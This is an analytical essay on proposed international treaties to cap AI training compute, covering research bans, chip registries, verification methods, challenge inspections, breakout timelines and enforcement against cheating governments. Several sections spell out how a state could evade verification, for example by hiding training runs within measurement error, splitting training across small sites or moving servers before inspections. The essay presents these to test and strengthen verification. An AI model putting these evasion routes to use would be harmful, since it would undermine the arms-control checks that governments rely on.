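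If a treaty is meant to hold capabilities steady, it would make more sense for the cap to fall automatically, at a rate set by an agreed estimate of g, unless the parties voted to stop it. The limit would then keep tightening if the parties couldn't agree.

### Precedents from ozone and chemical weapons

Some existing treaties let their parties change technical details without ratifying a new agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, parties can adjust the timetable for a chemical that the protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. In 1992 the parties used this procedure to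 bring forward the end of CFC production in developed countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, including its lists of chemicals. If its executive council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the parties decide at a conference. An approved change takes effect 180 days after notice. Scher and colleagues suggest that their agreement could make a similar distinction between amendments and technical changes.

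Even the simplified procedure can be slow. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding a group of Novichok nerve agents in October 2018, after an attack in Britain, and the change took effect in June 2020. Progress that triples effective compute each year would have multiplied it by about six over those twenty months.

The Montreal rule is the better model for a compute cap because no single state can veto a cut. The cap would be set in an annex, and the parties would agree in advance that a qualified majority could lower it. A shorter notice period would help, since effective compute would grow fourfold in six months at g = 16. The great powers may not accept majority voting, though, because losing a vote on a technology they regard as vital to their security is harder to tolerate than losing one on refrigerants.

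### Restricting research on algorithms

Lowering the cap can't work forever. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^21, which is what one H100 can compute in a month, after 6.3 years at g = 3 or 2.5 years at g = 16. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement, expects that compute limits would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

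The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify this work as either banned or controlled, meaning governments must monitor it. Parties couldn't fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

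Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is necessary here because AI capabilities could still improve through better algorithms if only compute were limited. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. They also expect that large gains remain to be found, since people learn from far less data than today's models need. Barnett adds that governments can almost never undo algorithmic progress, so a delay in restricting research has permanent effects.

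An imperfect ban could still help. If it reduced g from 3 to 1.5, outsiders would need 11.4 years instead of 4.2 to close a hundredfold gap with the central body.

These restrictions would considerably reduce scientific freedom. A lecturer could break the law by teaching a new training method, and officials would decide which methods were too dangerous to discuss. General and applied research are also hard to separate, because researchers may use the same technique to train a chatbot or a model that reads X-rays. Safety researchers would have a similar problem, since someone who works out why a model fails may also learn how to train a more capable one.

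The drafters' American precedents are not very reassuring. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. Until 1996 the United States also classed encryption as a defence article under its arms export rules. Scher and colleagues cite this as an example of restricting a technology, but the encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and a training algorithm would be just as easy to copy.

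The argument that a ban is feasible depends on how few people do the work. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of a group that small, but it would be harder to track the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Barnett, who supports a ban, warns that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might keep inspectors out of classified programmes. AI systems able to do research themselves would also make controls on human researchers far less effective.

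The right scope for a ban depends on where progress comes from. Epoch AI suggests that better data may explain most of it, in which case a ban limited to algorithms would miss the main source. The MIRI draft avoids this by including the selection and generation of data in its definition of frontier methods, but that brings much more everyday work under official control. If most gains depend on ever larger training runs, the cap itself would limit much of the progress, and the parties could begin with a narrower ban. The evidence doesn't yet show which is true, so a treaty should let the parties narrow the ban as well as widen it.

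### Conditions for lifting the caps

The MIRI agreement has no end date, and its drafters think the halt could last decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be long enough. Before lifting the restrictions, they would want the research field to have years of success in solving alignment problems and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Governments might add their own conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

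The conditions for lifting the caps appear in the drafters' commentary but not in the articles. Lifting the caps would require consensus in the executive council, so the United States or China could keep them in place for any reason, including commercial advantage. Some of the conditions would be harder to check than others. Inspectors could confirm that a monitored project existed, but the drafters don't specify whose agreement would count as a consensus on alignment. A long record of success would come mostly from models far weaker than the ones it was supposed to justify.

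Miotti and Wasil set a stricter condition in their preamble than in their articles. According to the preamble, nobody should create human-level AI until the international community is confident it can control it and has established the necessary governance. Article VI requires only that the agency have compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely. The stricter condition belongs in the articles, where it would bind the agency.

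The parties could also raise the cap gradually, and a research ban might make that safer. MIRI suggests that scaling laws might give solid predictions if a halt had stopped progress in algorithms and data. The parties could then forecast what a slightly larger training run would produce, allow the run, and compare the result with the forecast before raising the cap again.

The limits could also end for a much worse reason. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might come to suspect that a secret project is close to superintelligence. They would then have to either keep the treaty and risk the project succeeding, or abandon the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

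## Verifying the limits

A government will hold its own developers to a cap only if it can check that rival governments are doing the same. Inspectors therefore have to find AI chips, check what the declared ones are used for, and look for undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government intent on cheating will exploit whichever check is weakest. Close supervision of declared data centres achieves little if inspectors can miss a hidden one.

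Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times the MIRI draft's ban threshold and 400 times its approval threshold. Methods that work on projects of that size may fail on the much smaller ones that MIRI wants to control.

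### Finding the chips

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a *covered cluster* is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, if connections totaling more than 25 gigabits per second link their machines, or if they work together on one job over any network. Two servers with eight H100s each in a building would be exempt, but three would be covered.

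Owners would keep their chips but would have to house covered clusters in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, while a university with 40 chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find and register every covered cluster, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the technical body would have to approve each move. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

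The drafters chose 16 chips partly because so few would be too slow for a prohibited training run. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and the drafters assume that it achieves half of that in practice:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At this speed, the chips would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, they would take five years to reach the ban threshold.

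This calculation leaves out the separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold the same chips would reach in 73 days. Someone could break that ban by downloading a capable model from before the treaty and training it further on unmonitored hardware. This seems a more likely violation than a two-year training run, because the starting model is already useful. The drafters accept that the limit on unmonitored chips might have to fall to 8 H100s, but that would only double the time needed.

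Better algorithms would also make the 16-chip limit less effective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would need to watch for clusters a third the size of the previous year's. The limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

Small clusters are also the hardest to find. The table shows how hard the drafters think sites of each size are to find and how long each would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, using the same assumptions about speed.

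| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site | Target date for registering all sites above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Hard to hide | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Intelligence services can probably find it | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

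Sites with around 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because they could break the ban in 12 days and might still escape notice. With the same power use per chip as Meta's Llama 3 cluster, such a site would draw about 1.7 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in an industrial area.

The target dates come from an implementation plan in the draft's appendix, and the last one conflicts with the treaty text. The text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the plan allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A country that followed the plan would be in breach from the fifth month. The drafters mention staged deadlines as an alternative, with the largest sites first. Staged deadlines would be more realistic but would give governments longer to hide chips.

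Governments have good tools for finding privately owned chips. They can require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and pay people to hand chips over. Police can also pose as buyers on the black market. These tools are much less reassuring to other governments when the state owns the chips. American officials would have to trust Chinese police to search for clusters belonging to the Chinese army, and Chinese officials would have to rely on American police in the same way.

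Smuggling makes the starting inventory uncertain. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they cite no source for this range. Even the lower figure would fill 100 sites of 1,000 chips. Because the smugglers were evading American export controls and not Chinese law, many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, where the Chinese authorities could easily find them. A treaty could encourage honest declarations by promising no penalties for smuggled chips registered before the deadline.

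Once chips are on the register, inspectors can check a random sample, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If a country has registered N chips and secretly moved m of them, inspectors who look for n at random have roughly this chance of discovering that at least one is missing:

1 − (1 − n/N)^m

If a country has a million chips and has moved 1,000 of them, checking about 3,000 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of noticing. If it has moved only 16, they would have to check about 170,000 for the same chance. Sampling can therefore detect large diversions with relatively few checks, but needs far more to detect small ones. It also can't reveal chips that never appeared on the register.

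The MIRI draft would keep new chips from going missing by monitoring them from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors would follow the manufacture of processors and high-speed memory, then packaging, testing and assembly. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft describes this as feasible because most AI chips probably come from two or three TSMC plants, and two or three companies dominate the memory supply. It acknowledges that China is developing its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would know less well.

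Production monitoring would have to be extremely accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors lost track of one in a thousand chips from a batch of 2 million, the missing 2,000 could perform 10^24 operations in about six days.

A register of owners also doesn't show who is using the chips. Developers can rent computing power in another country, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes combining a worldwide chip registry with identity checks on customers, like those banks carry out. The MIRI draft instead relies on monitoring the facility regardless of who rents it, but this works only in countries that have joined the treaty.

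### Checking what declared chips do

Inspectors at a declared data centre have to establish that the operator did the work it reported and nothing else. They can check the reported work by repeating some of it, a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 for enforcing rules on large training runs. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training and records the data and code used between them. An inspector picks an interval at random, starts from the copy saved at its beginning, repeats the computation on trusted chips, and compares the result with the next copy.

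Repeating a random sample of intervals takes only a fraction of the original compute. If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, an inspector who repeats 60 random ones has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. But results can differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept an approximate match, which gives a dishonest developer some room to fabricate results. Baker and colleagues describe further tests for such fabrications but regard the problem as unsolved.

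Repeating the declared work can't reveal a second, secret training run on the same chips. Inspectors could look for one by using power consumption, heat or electromagnetic signals to estimate the chips' total work, then subtracting the declared work. But a small secret run could fall within the estimate's margin of error. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would account for only 0.8 per cent of the year's work. If inspectors could measure the total only to within 5 per cent, the operator could hide six such runs.

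The same measurements would be far more useful under a high cap. The cluster couldn't reach Forethought's threshold of 10^27 FLOP in a year even if all its work were secret. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that external sensors suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable.

Limiting the connections between chips may work better for a low cap. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while chips that only run a finished model need much less communication. Scher and colleagues suggest installing slow network cables so that a data centre can run existing models but can't train large new ones. The cables wouldn't stop an operator from training inside a single eight-chip server, but one server would need four years to reach the main ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. It would reach the post-training limit in about five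 months, so the cables would enforce the main ban much better than the post-training limit.

Inspectors could also attach network taps, which record samples of the data passing between chips. If the operator had declared it was running a chatbot, training traffic would show the declaration was false. Tapping every link would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware, and the operator would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. Taps between servers would be easier to install but capture only part of the traffic.

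The number of monitoring devices could also be a problem. The MIRI drafters cite nuclear safeguards as a precedent for continuous monitoring, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses only about 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might need a device on every AI chip, or millions of devices in all, to keep margins of error small. A sensor on each server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

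#### Checks built into chips

A chip with suitable security features could record its own work. *Secure boot* ensures that the chip starts only with approved software, which could sign a record of each job so that the operator couldn't alter it later. With *offline licensing*, the chip would slow down unless it regularly received a new licence. A hidden cluster would soon become useless, but whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, each government could issue licences to its own operators while inspectors watched.

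Existing chips are not secure enough to use for verification. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high official certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

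Estimates of how long better chips would take vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of two to five years to develop protection against governments that would try to cheat but feared getting caught. Producing enough new chips might take another four years, although the drafters hope engineers could modify existing ones in one or two, which makes the total three to nine years. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic expected a usable system in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

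Little money has gone into the problem. Baker and colleagues listed $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of designs and expected another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. More funding would show whether the optimists are right and would cost very little compared with replacing the chips.

#### What inspectors could do today

For the next few years, a treaty would depend mainly on on-site inspectors. The MIRI draft calls for them to have continuing physical access, supported by cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the technical body couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. This is a sensible default for preventing superintelligence, but it could shut down a hospital's computers because the technology to verify their use doesn't exist yet.

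Limits are harder to verify at military and intelligence sites. The draft lets sensitive facilities rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Armed forces might not accept anything stricter, but anyone running a secret project would then have good reason to move it to a military site.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes exercises in which specialists look for ways to evade the checks. Governments could begin these before agreeing on a treaty, perhaps by having one team hide a training run on a real cluster and another try to find it. The results would give negotiators a measured margin of error to use in setting the cap.

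### Looking for undeclared work

Satellites can find the largest secret sites. A facility with 10,000 or more H100s usually has a large building, an electrical substation and a visible heat signature. Transmission lines also show up on public satellite images. An operator might hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter. Burying new lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging. Building under water would hide the site itself, but few companies have the expertise, and their employees might reveal the project.

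The technical body would have no spy satellites or agents of its own. Under the MIRI draft, governments would use their existing intelligence services and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide sites from them. No new organisation could match those services' capabilities, but smaller countries would depend on what the great powers chose to tell them. Baker and colleagues argue that other countries could rely on the United States and China to expose each other's cheating, because each would have an interest in doing so. That fails if the two agree to overlook each other's violations.

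#### Training across many small sites

A developer could avoid building a large site by splitting a training run among several small ones. The MIRI draft prohibits this, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to discover that small, apparently unrelated groups of chips were working together.

Slow connections used to be a strong natural barrier to training one model across several sites. Suppose that each site has 16 H100s and the model has 10 billion parameters. If a site processes 2 million tokens in each training step, the step takes about 7.6 seconds. The resulting corrections take up 20 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers and would take 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the sites exchanged corrections after every step, they would spend about 95 per cent of their time waiting.

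If each site instead worked alone for 500 steps before exchanging results, the waiting would fall to about 4 per cent. But the model would probably learn less from each operation, because the copies at different sites would diverge between exchanges. This loss of efficiency would add to the loss from waiting, and its size depends on the model and the training method.

Distributed training would remain practical even if it wasted much of the compute. Four 16-chip sites could perform 10^24 operations in six months. To do the same useful work, the developer would need eight sites if half the compute were wasted, and 40 if 90 per cent were wasted. At the drafters' price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for 40 sites would cost about $20 million, which a government or large company could easily afford.

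The best defence is to track chip purchases. Somebody has to buy the 640 chips for those 40 sites, and Baker and colleagues expect chain-of-custody records and whistleblowers to remain useful even when the sites are small. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and would not have to register every chip. Registering every new data-centre chip, even when the buyer owns only a few, would hinder distributed training more than lowering the cluster limit from 16 to 8. If developers learned to train on thousands of ordinary home computers, registration wouldn't help, and inspectors would have to rely mainly on informants.

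#### Informants and interviews

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of n people has an independent probability p of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a project, a project of 287 people has a 94 per cent chance of being exposed, and a project of ten has about a 10 per cent chance. These figures assume that people act independently, which overstates the chance of exposure because a government would choose loyal staff and threaten all of them with the same punishment. Projects may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

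The MIRI draft would protect informants from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and contract terms that forbade them to report violations would be unenforceable. Countries would offer informants and their families asylum and arrange safe travel. The drafters hesitate over cash rewards, which governments might see as paying their citizens to defect. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of what their employer has told the inspectors, since an engineer might otherwise never realise that a declaration was false. Staff could also meet the inspectors regularly in person.

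Interviews could expose violations that nobody chose to report, because a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, monitor where they were employed, and place auditors in organisations with high-risk projects. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, such as intimidation by foreign officials, but few people would admit to a secret state programme in front of an official from that state. Interviewees should therefore be able to speak to inspectors alone if they wish.

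#### Challenge inspections

A tip is useful only if inspectors can visit the site. Any party to the MIRI agreement could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the executive council's decision. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors.

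A challenge inspection requires consensus in the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that the political consequences of making an accusation also deter governments.

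*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that leaders are strongly committed to cooperation. If they are, a veto would rarely matter, but a treaty needs challenge inspections most when one party's commitment is in doubt. At a minimum, the country under suspicion should have no vote. With only two council members, the United States and China could then each order inspections in the other country whenever they liked, so the annual limit on inspections would become the main protection against harassment.

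That limit is 20 inspections per country per year, unless the council agrees to change it. If a country had hidden 100,000 chips in 100 sites, inspectors would need five years to visit them all, even if every tip was correct. Twenty inspections a year is reasonable for investigating a few suspicious buildings but far too low for checking a poor inventory. Finding one undeclared site should therefore automatically allow more inspections in that country.

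The 24-hour delay matters less for large sites than for small ones. Nobody could get 1,000 chips past officials at the gate, although an operator could erase the data, leaving inspectors with proof of an undeclared cluster but no record of what it had trained. Two or three servers would fit in a van. Because searches begin only once the council has decided, a government with a seat on the council would have time to move the servers during the debate.

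### Protecting secrets

Inspection gives a rival a reason to enter a company's most sensitive buildings. A sensor could contain a hidden transmitter, and an inspector could memorise a valuable training method. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published designs for monitoring devices. The host would scan the devices, take apart a random sample and control what they could transmit.

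One proposal for testing the model itself is a *trusted cluster* with two layers of security. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they can trust the results. The host controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and searches everyone who leaves. Model weights and training records can enter, but only a short answer comes out, such as whether the training run stayed below the cap.

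Limiting the cluster's output to a small number of yes-or-no answers protects model weights very well. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 16-bit numbers contains about 1.1 × 10^12 bits. At 1,000 answers a day, stealing it would take about three million years. But an efficient training method may take only a page to describe, or a few thousand bits, which a dishonest test could leak in days. The host would therefore need to examine the questions as well as count the answers.

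Human auditors are better at following up unexpected results, but they remember what they see. One proposal would keep volunteer auditors in physical isolation. AI agents could do the work instead, and their operators could wipe the agents' memory afterwards. But after the break-ins of 2026, few governments would want a rival's AI agent exploring their data centres.

Some tools for private testing already exist. *Confidential computing*, a feature of recent chips, lets a developer supply a model and an evaluator supply a test without seeing each other's material. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that confidential computing probably couldn't withstand every attack by a government. For the most sensitive work, the board suggests neutral data centres that rival countries would build and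 guard together.

The MIRI draft undermines some of these protections. It requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. If a French company submitted its training code for approval, the governments of its two strongest competitors would be entitled to the code too. The two governments could check compliance from the compute total, the result of the repeated samples and the list of methods used, without needing every company's code. A treaty that gives them the code would discourage other countries from joining.

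### Inspecting the central body

The central body needs inspectors too, even if it has no research laboratory. MIRI's technical body would probably need its own cluster to repeat training samples and test models. The draft makes governments responsible for monitoring covered clusters and has the technical body coordinate that work, so the body would help organise the monitoring of its own computers. The United States and China would have access to all its information, which provides some check. Other members should have a check as well, perhaps through a small audit office with staff chosen by countries outside the executive council.

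A central body that trained large models would be easy to find but harder to hold to account. MAGIC would occupy a single known site, and the TAISC laboratory has a numerical limit that outsiders could check. With 25,000 H100s, the laboratory could train a model to that limit, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, in a month, so inspectors would need to follow individual models throughout the year to make sure none received several months' worth of training.

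Inspectors need a separate budget and the right to report directly to every member state, because they could hardly stop one of the laboratory's projects if they depended on its director for their jobs. Baker and colleagues note that host governments may trust a third party more readily than a rival, although a new organisation would take time to set up and would have no intelligence service. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries. In Forethought's project, most founding members should also have to agree on the choice of inspectors. Otherwise, the United States could use its 52 per cent of the votes to appoint people who answered mainly to Washington.

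Countries outside the project have the strongest reason to want an inspection. If China stayed out of Forethought's coalition, it would want evidence that the coalition was not training a system for use against it. The members would never let Chinese officials examine the model, but they could let a neutral team measure the compute and confirm that the training runs matched an agreed schedule. Without such evidence, China would have to assume that the coalition was training a system to use against it, and the project would intensify the race it was meant to end.

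The planned secrecy rules for MAGIC include prison for leaks, a threat that would also frighten anyone who wanted to report that the laboratory had exceeded its limit or ignored a failed safety test. The treaty should therefore give every employee a private channel to the inspectors and exempt its use from the secrecy rules. The inspectors would need the same security clearance as the researchers, because a report of a broken limit might also describe how it was broken.

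## Enforcing the limits

A compute cap can fail because a company breaks its country's law, or because a government cheats on the treaty, withdraws from it, or never joins. The drafts treat these failures differently.

| Failure | Miotti and Wasil | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company breaks national law | Tested plan to halt the run, report to the UN Security Council | National bans, with penalties for forbidden research | Left to members |
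| A party cheats | Negotiation | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort | Enforcement by two-thirds vote |
| A party withdraws | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice and surrender of chips | No clause |
| A state never joins | No specific measure | No AI chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | No AI trade unless "in good standing" |

### Companies that break the law

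A company is the easiest offender to stop, because its government controls the courts, the police and the electricity supply. Miotti and Wasil propose that each government write an emergency plan and test it regularly. Officials would have to show that they could stop a training run before it crossed the threshold or immediately afterwards, or cut off customers' access to a dangerous model. Governments would also report to the UN Security Council any group they suspected of building highly dangerous AI.

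The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website requires a government that discovers an illegal training run to halt it and report it. The run can resume only with the agency's approval, but the training article doesn't require anyone to delete the partly trained model. Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession would be useful here because it also makes keeping that model illegal, although the ban causes problems for older models.

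None of the drafts sets the size of a penalty. Scher and colleagues ask for penalties severe enough to deter banned research and cite the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. For a company that weighs only money, a fine deters if

fine > gain from the violation / chance of getting caught

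If an illegal model were worth $100 million and the chance of getting caught were 20 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter its developer. A start-up would go bankrupt before paying that, so prison terms for directors and a ban on buying chips would probably deter it more. Scher and colleagues also see a use for incentives. From 1994 an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills, and AI researchers who lost their jobs under a treaty could receive similar help.

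### Governments that cheat

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a party that suspects another of a violation sends a complaint. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The executive council can then order closer monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

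Because the council needs American and Chinese consensus, it couldn't find either country in breach without that country's vote. An appeal to the UN Security Council would also fail, since both countries have a veto there. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority, so eight votes could find a great power in breach. This rule is better for enforcement, but it makes the United States and China less likely to sign.

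Sanctions and export controls stop a country from getting more chips, but the chips it already has keep working. Whether sanctions take effect in time depends on how much training the government can do with those chips.

### How fast a breakout could be

A *breakout* is a dash to train a prohibited system before others can stop it. The time it takes depends on the chips already in place. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed delivers

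100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

| Size of the training run | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290 days |

Most of the drafts would let such data centres keep running so that people could still use existing models. A government could therefore expel the inspectors and exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP the same day. In the five days that Scher and colleagues allow for an explanation, the same chips could perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations, 17 times the cap. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

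So a low cap gives other governments almost no warning before someone breaks it, but it can still warn them before anyone builds something dangerous. Suppose training a catastrophic system would take 10^27 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24, the run would break the limit on the first day, and other governments would have more than nine months to react. Under a cap of 10^27, the run would stay within the limit until the day it finished. Nobody knows the true figure, however, and if it were 10^25, even the low cap would leave only three days.

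These times also shrink as algorithms improve and data centres grow. If algorithms became three times as efficient and the data centre doubled in size every year, the 290 days would fall to 48 after one year and to eight after two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of an AI pause. As computing power grows, a country that cheats in secret needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is general and is a reason to limit the growth of monitored data centres as well as what they do.

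Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to propose dismantling because it would take away AI services people already use, and they are optimistic that good verification and political will would be enough.

Governments need time to agree on a response, so while large data centres are operating, the response has to be prepared in advance. Scher and colleagues list options that they left out of their draft: switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that need regular licences from several countries, and data centres in third countries that could seize them. The slow network cables used to hinder training in a declared data centre would also help, because a cheat would first have to replace them throughout the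 site. Sanctions that begin automatically when inspectors lose access would be slower to work but much easier to negotiate.

### The incentives of Washington and Beijing

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security features built into AI chips, treats a treaty as a pause that either side can end by restarting the race. Whoever defects first gains some advantage, so the most stable treaty is the one that makes this advantage smallest. Adding the dangers of the race and the cost of punishment gives a rough test. Cheating pays if

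Δ × W > q × X + S

Here Δ is the increase in the cheat's chance of winning the race, W is the value of winning, q is the added chance of a catastrophe, X is the loss from that catastrophe, and S is the cost of sanctions.

Suppose a government considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. If it puts q, the probability of catastrophe, at 10 per cent, the expected loss equals the whole value of winning, and cheating can't be worthwhile even if it guarantees victory. If it puts q at 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is only a hundredth of that value. Cheating would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning by little more than one percentage point, unless sanctions made up the difference. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory because they think a race to superintelligence would destroy the winner too. That is true for a government that shares their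 view of the danger, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has behaved as if it does.

Fast detection shortens the head start one side can gain by cheating. If inspectors notice a violation almost immediately, the cheat has only hours to gain a decisive advantage before the other side restarts its own training. If detection takes a day and both sides have similar data centres, the head start is about a day. Such a short lead may deter an open breakout, but the punishment is a renewed race, which the treaty was supposed to prevent. A secret project is more attractive because its head start could last for months.

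The two countries also have different things to lose. The United States would give up some of its lead, though perhaps less than American officials fear. In Gan's model, the country behind advances partly by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests.

China still wants foreign chips and chipmaking machines, so the threat of losing both gives it a reason to comply. That reason will weaken as China's own factories improve. Because a halt might last decades, negotiators would need to put other incentives in place before China can supply itself.

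### Enforcement inside China

One critic argues, based on an analysis of Chinese politics, that the enforcement plan in *A Narrow Path* would fail in China without a major redesign. The analysis relies on evidence from other industries because there is no record of enforcing an AI treaty.

*A Narrow Path* depends on national regulators with considerable independence from politicians. They could stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. The critic doubts that a regulator in a one-party state could use these powers against a company that senior officials wanted to succeed. Such a regulator might begin with small concessions, such as accepting an understated training total, and end by concealing a prohibited project.

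Local government is the next problem, because provincial leaders gain from the investment and prestige that AI companies and data centres bring. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. These practices declined only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Finally, the critic expects the national government to reconsider the treaty once China can make enough advanced chips.

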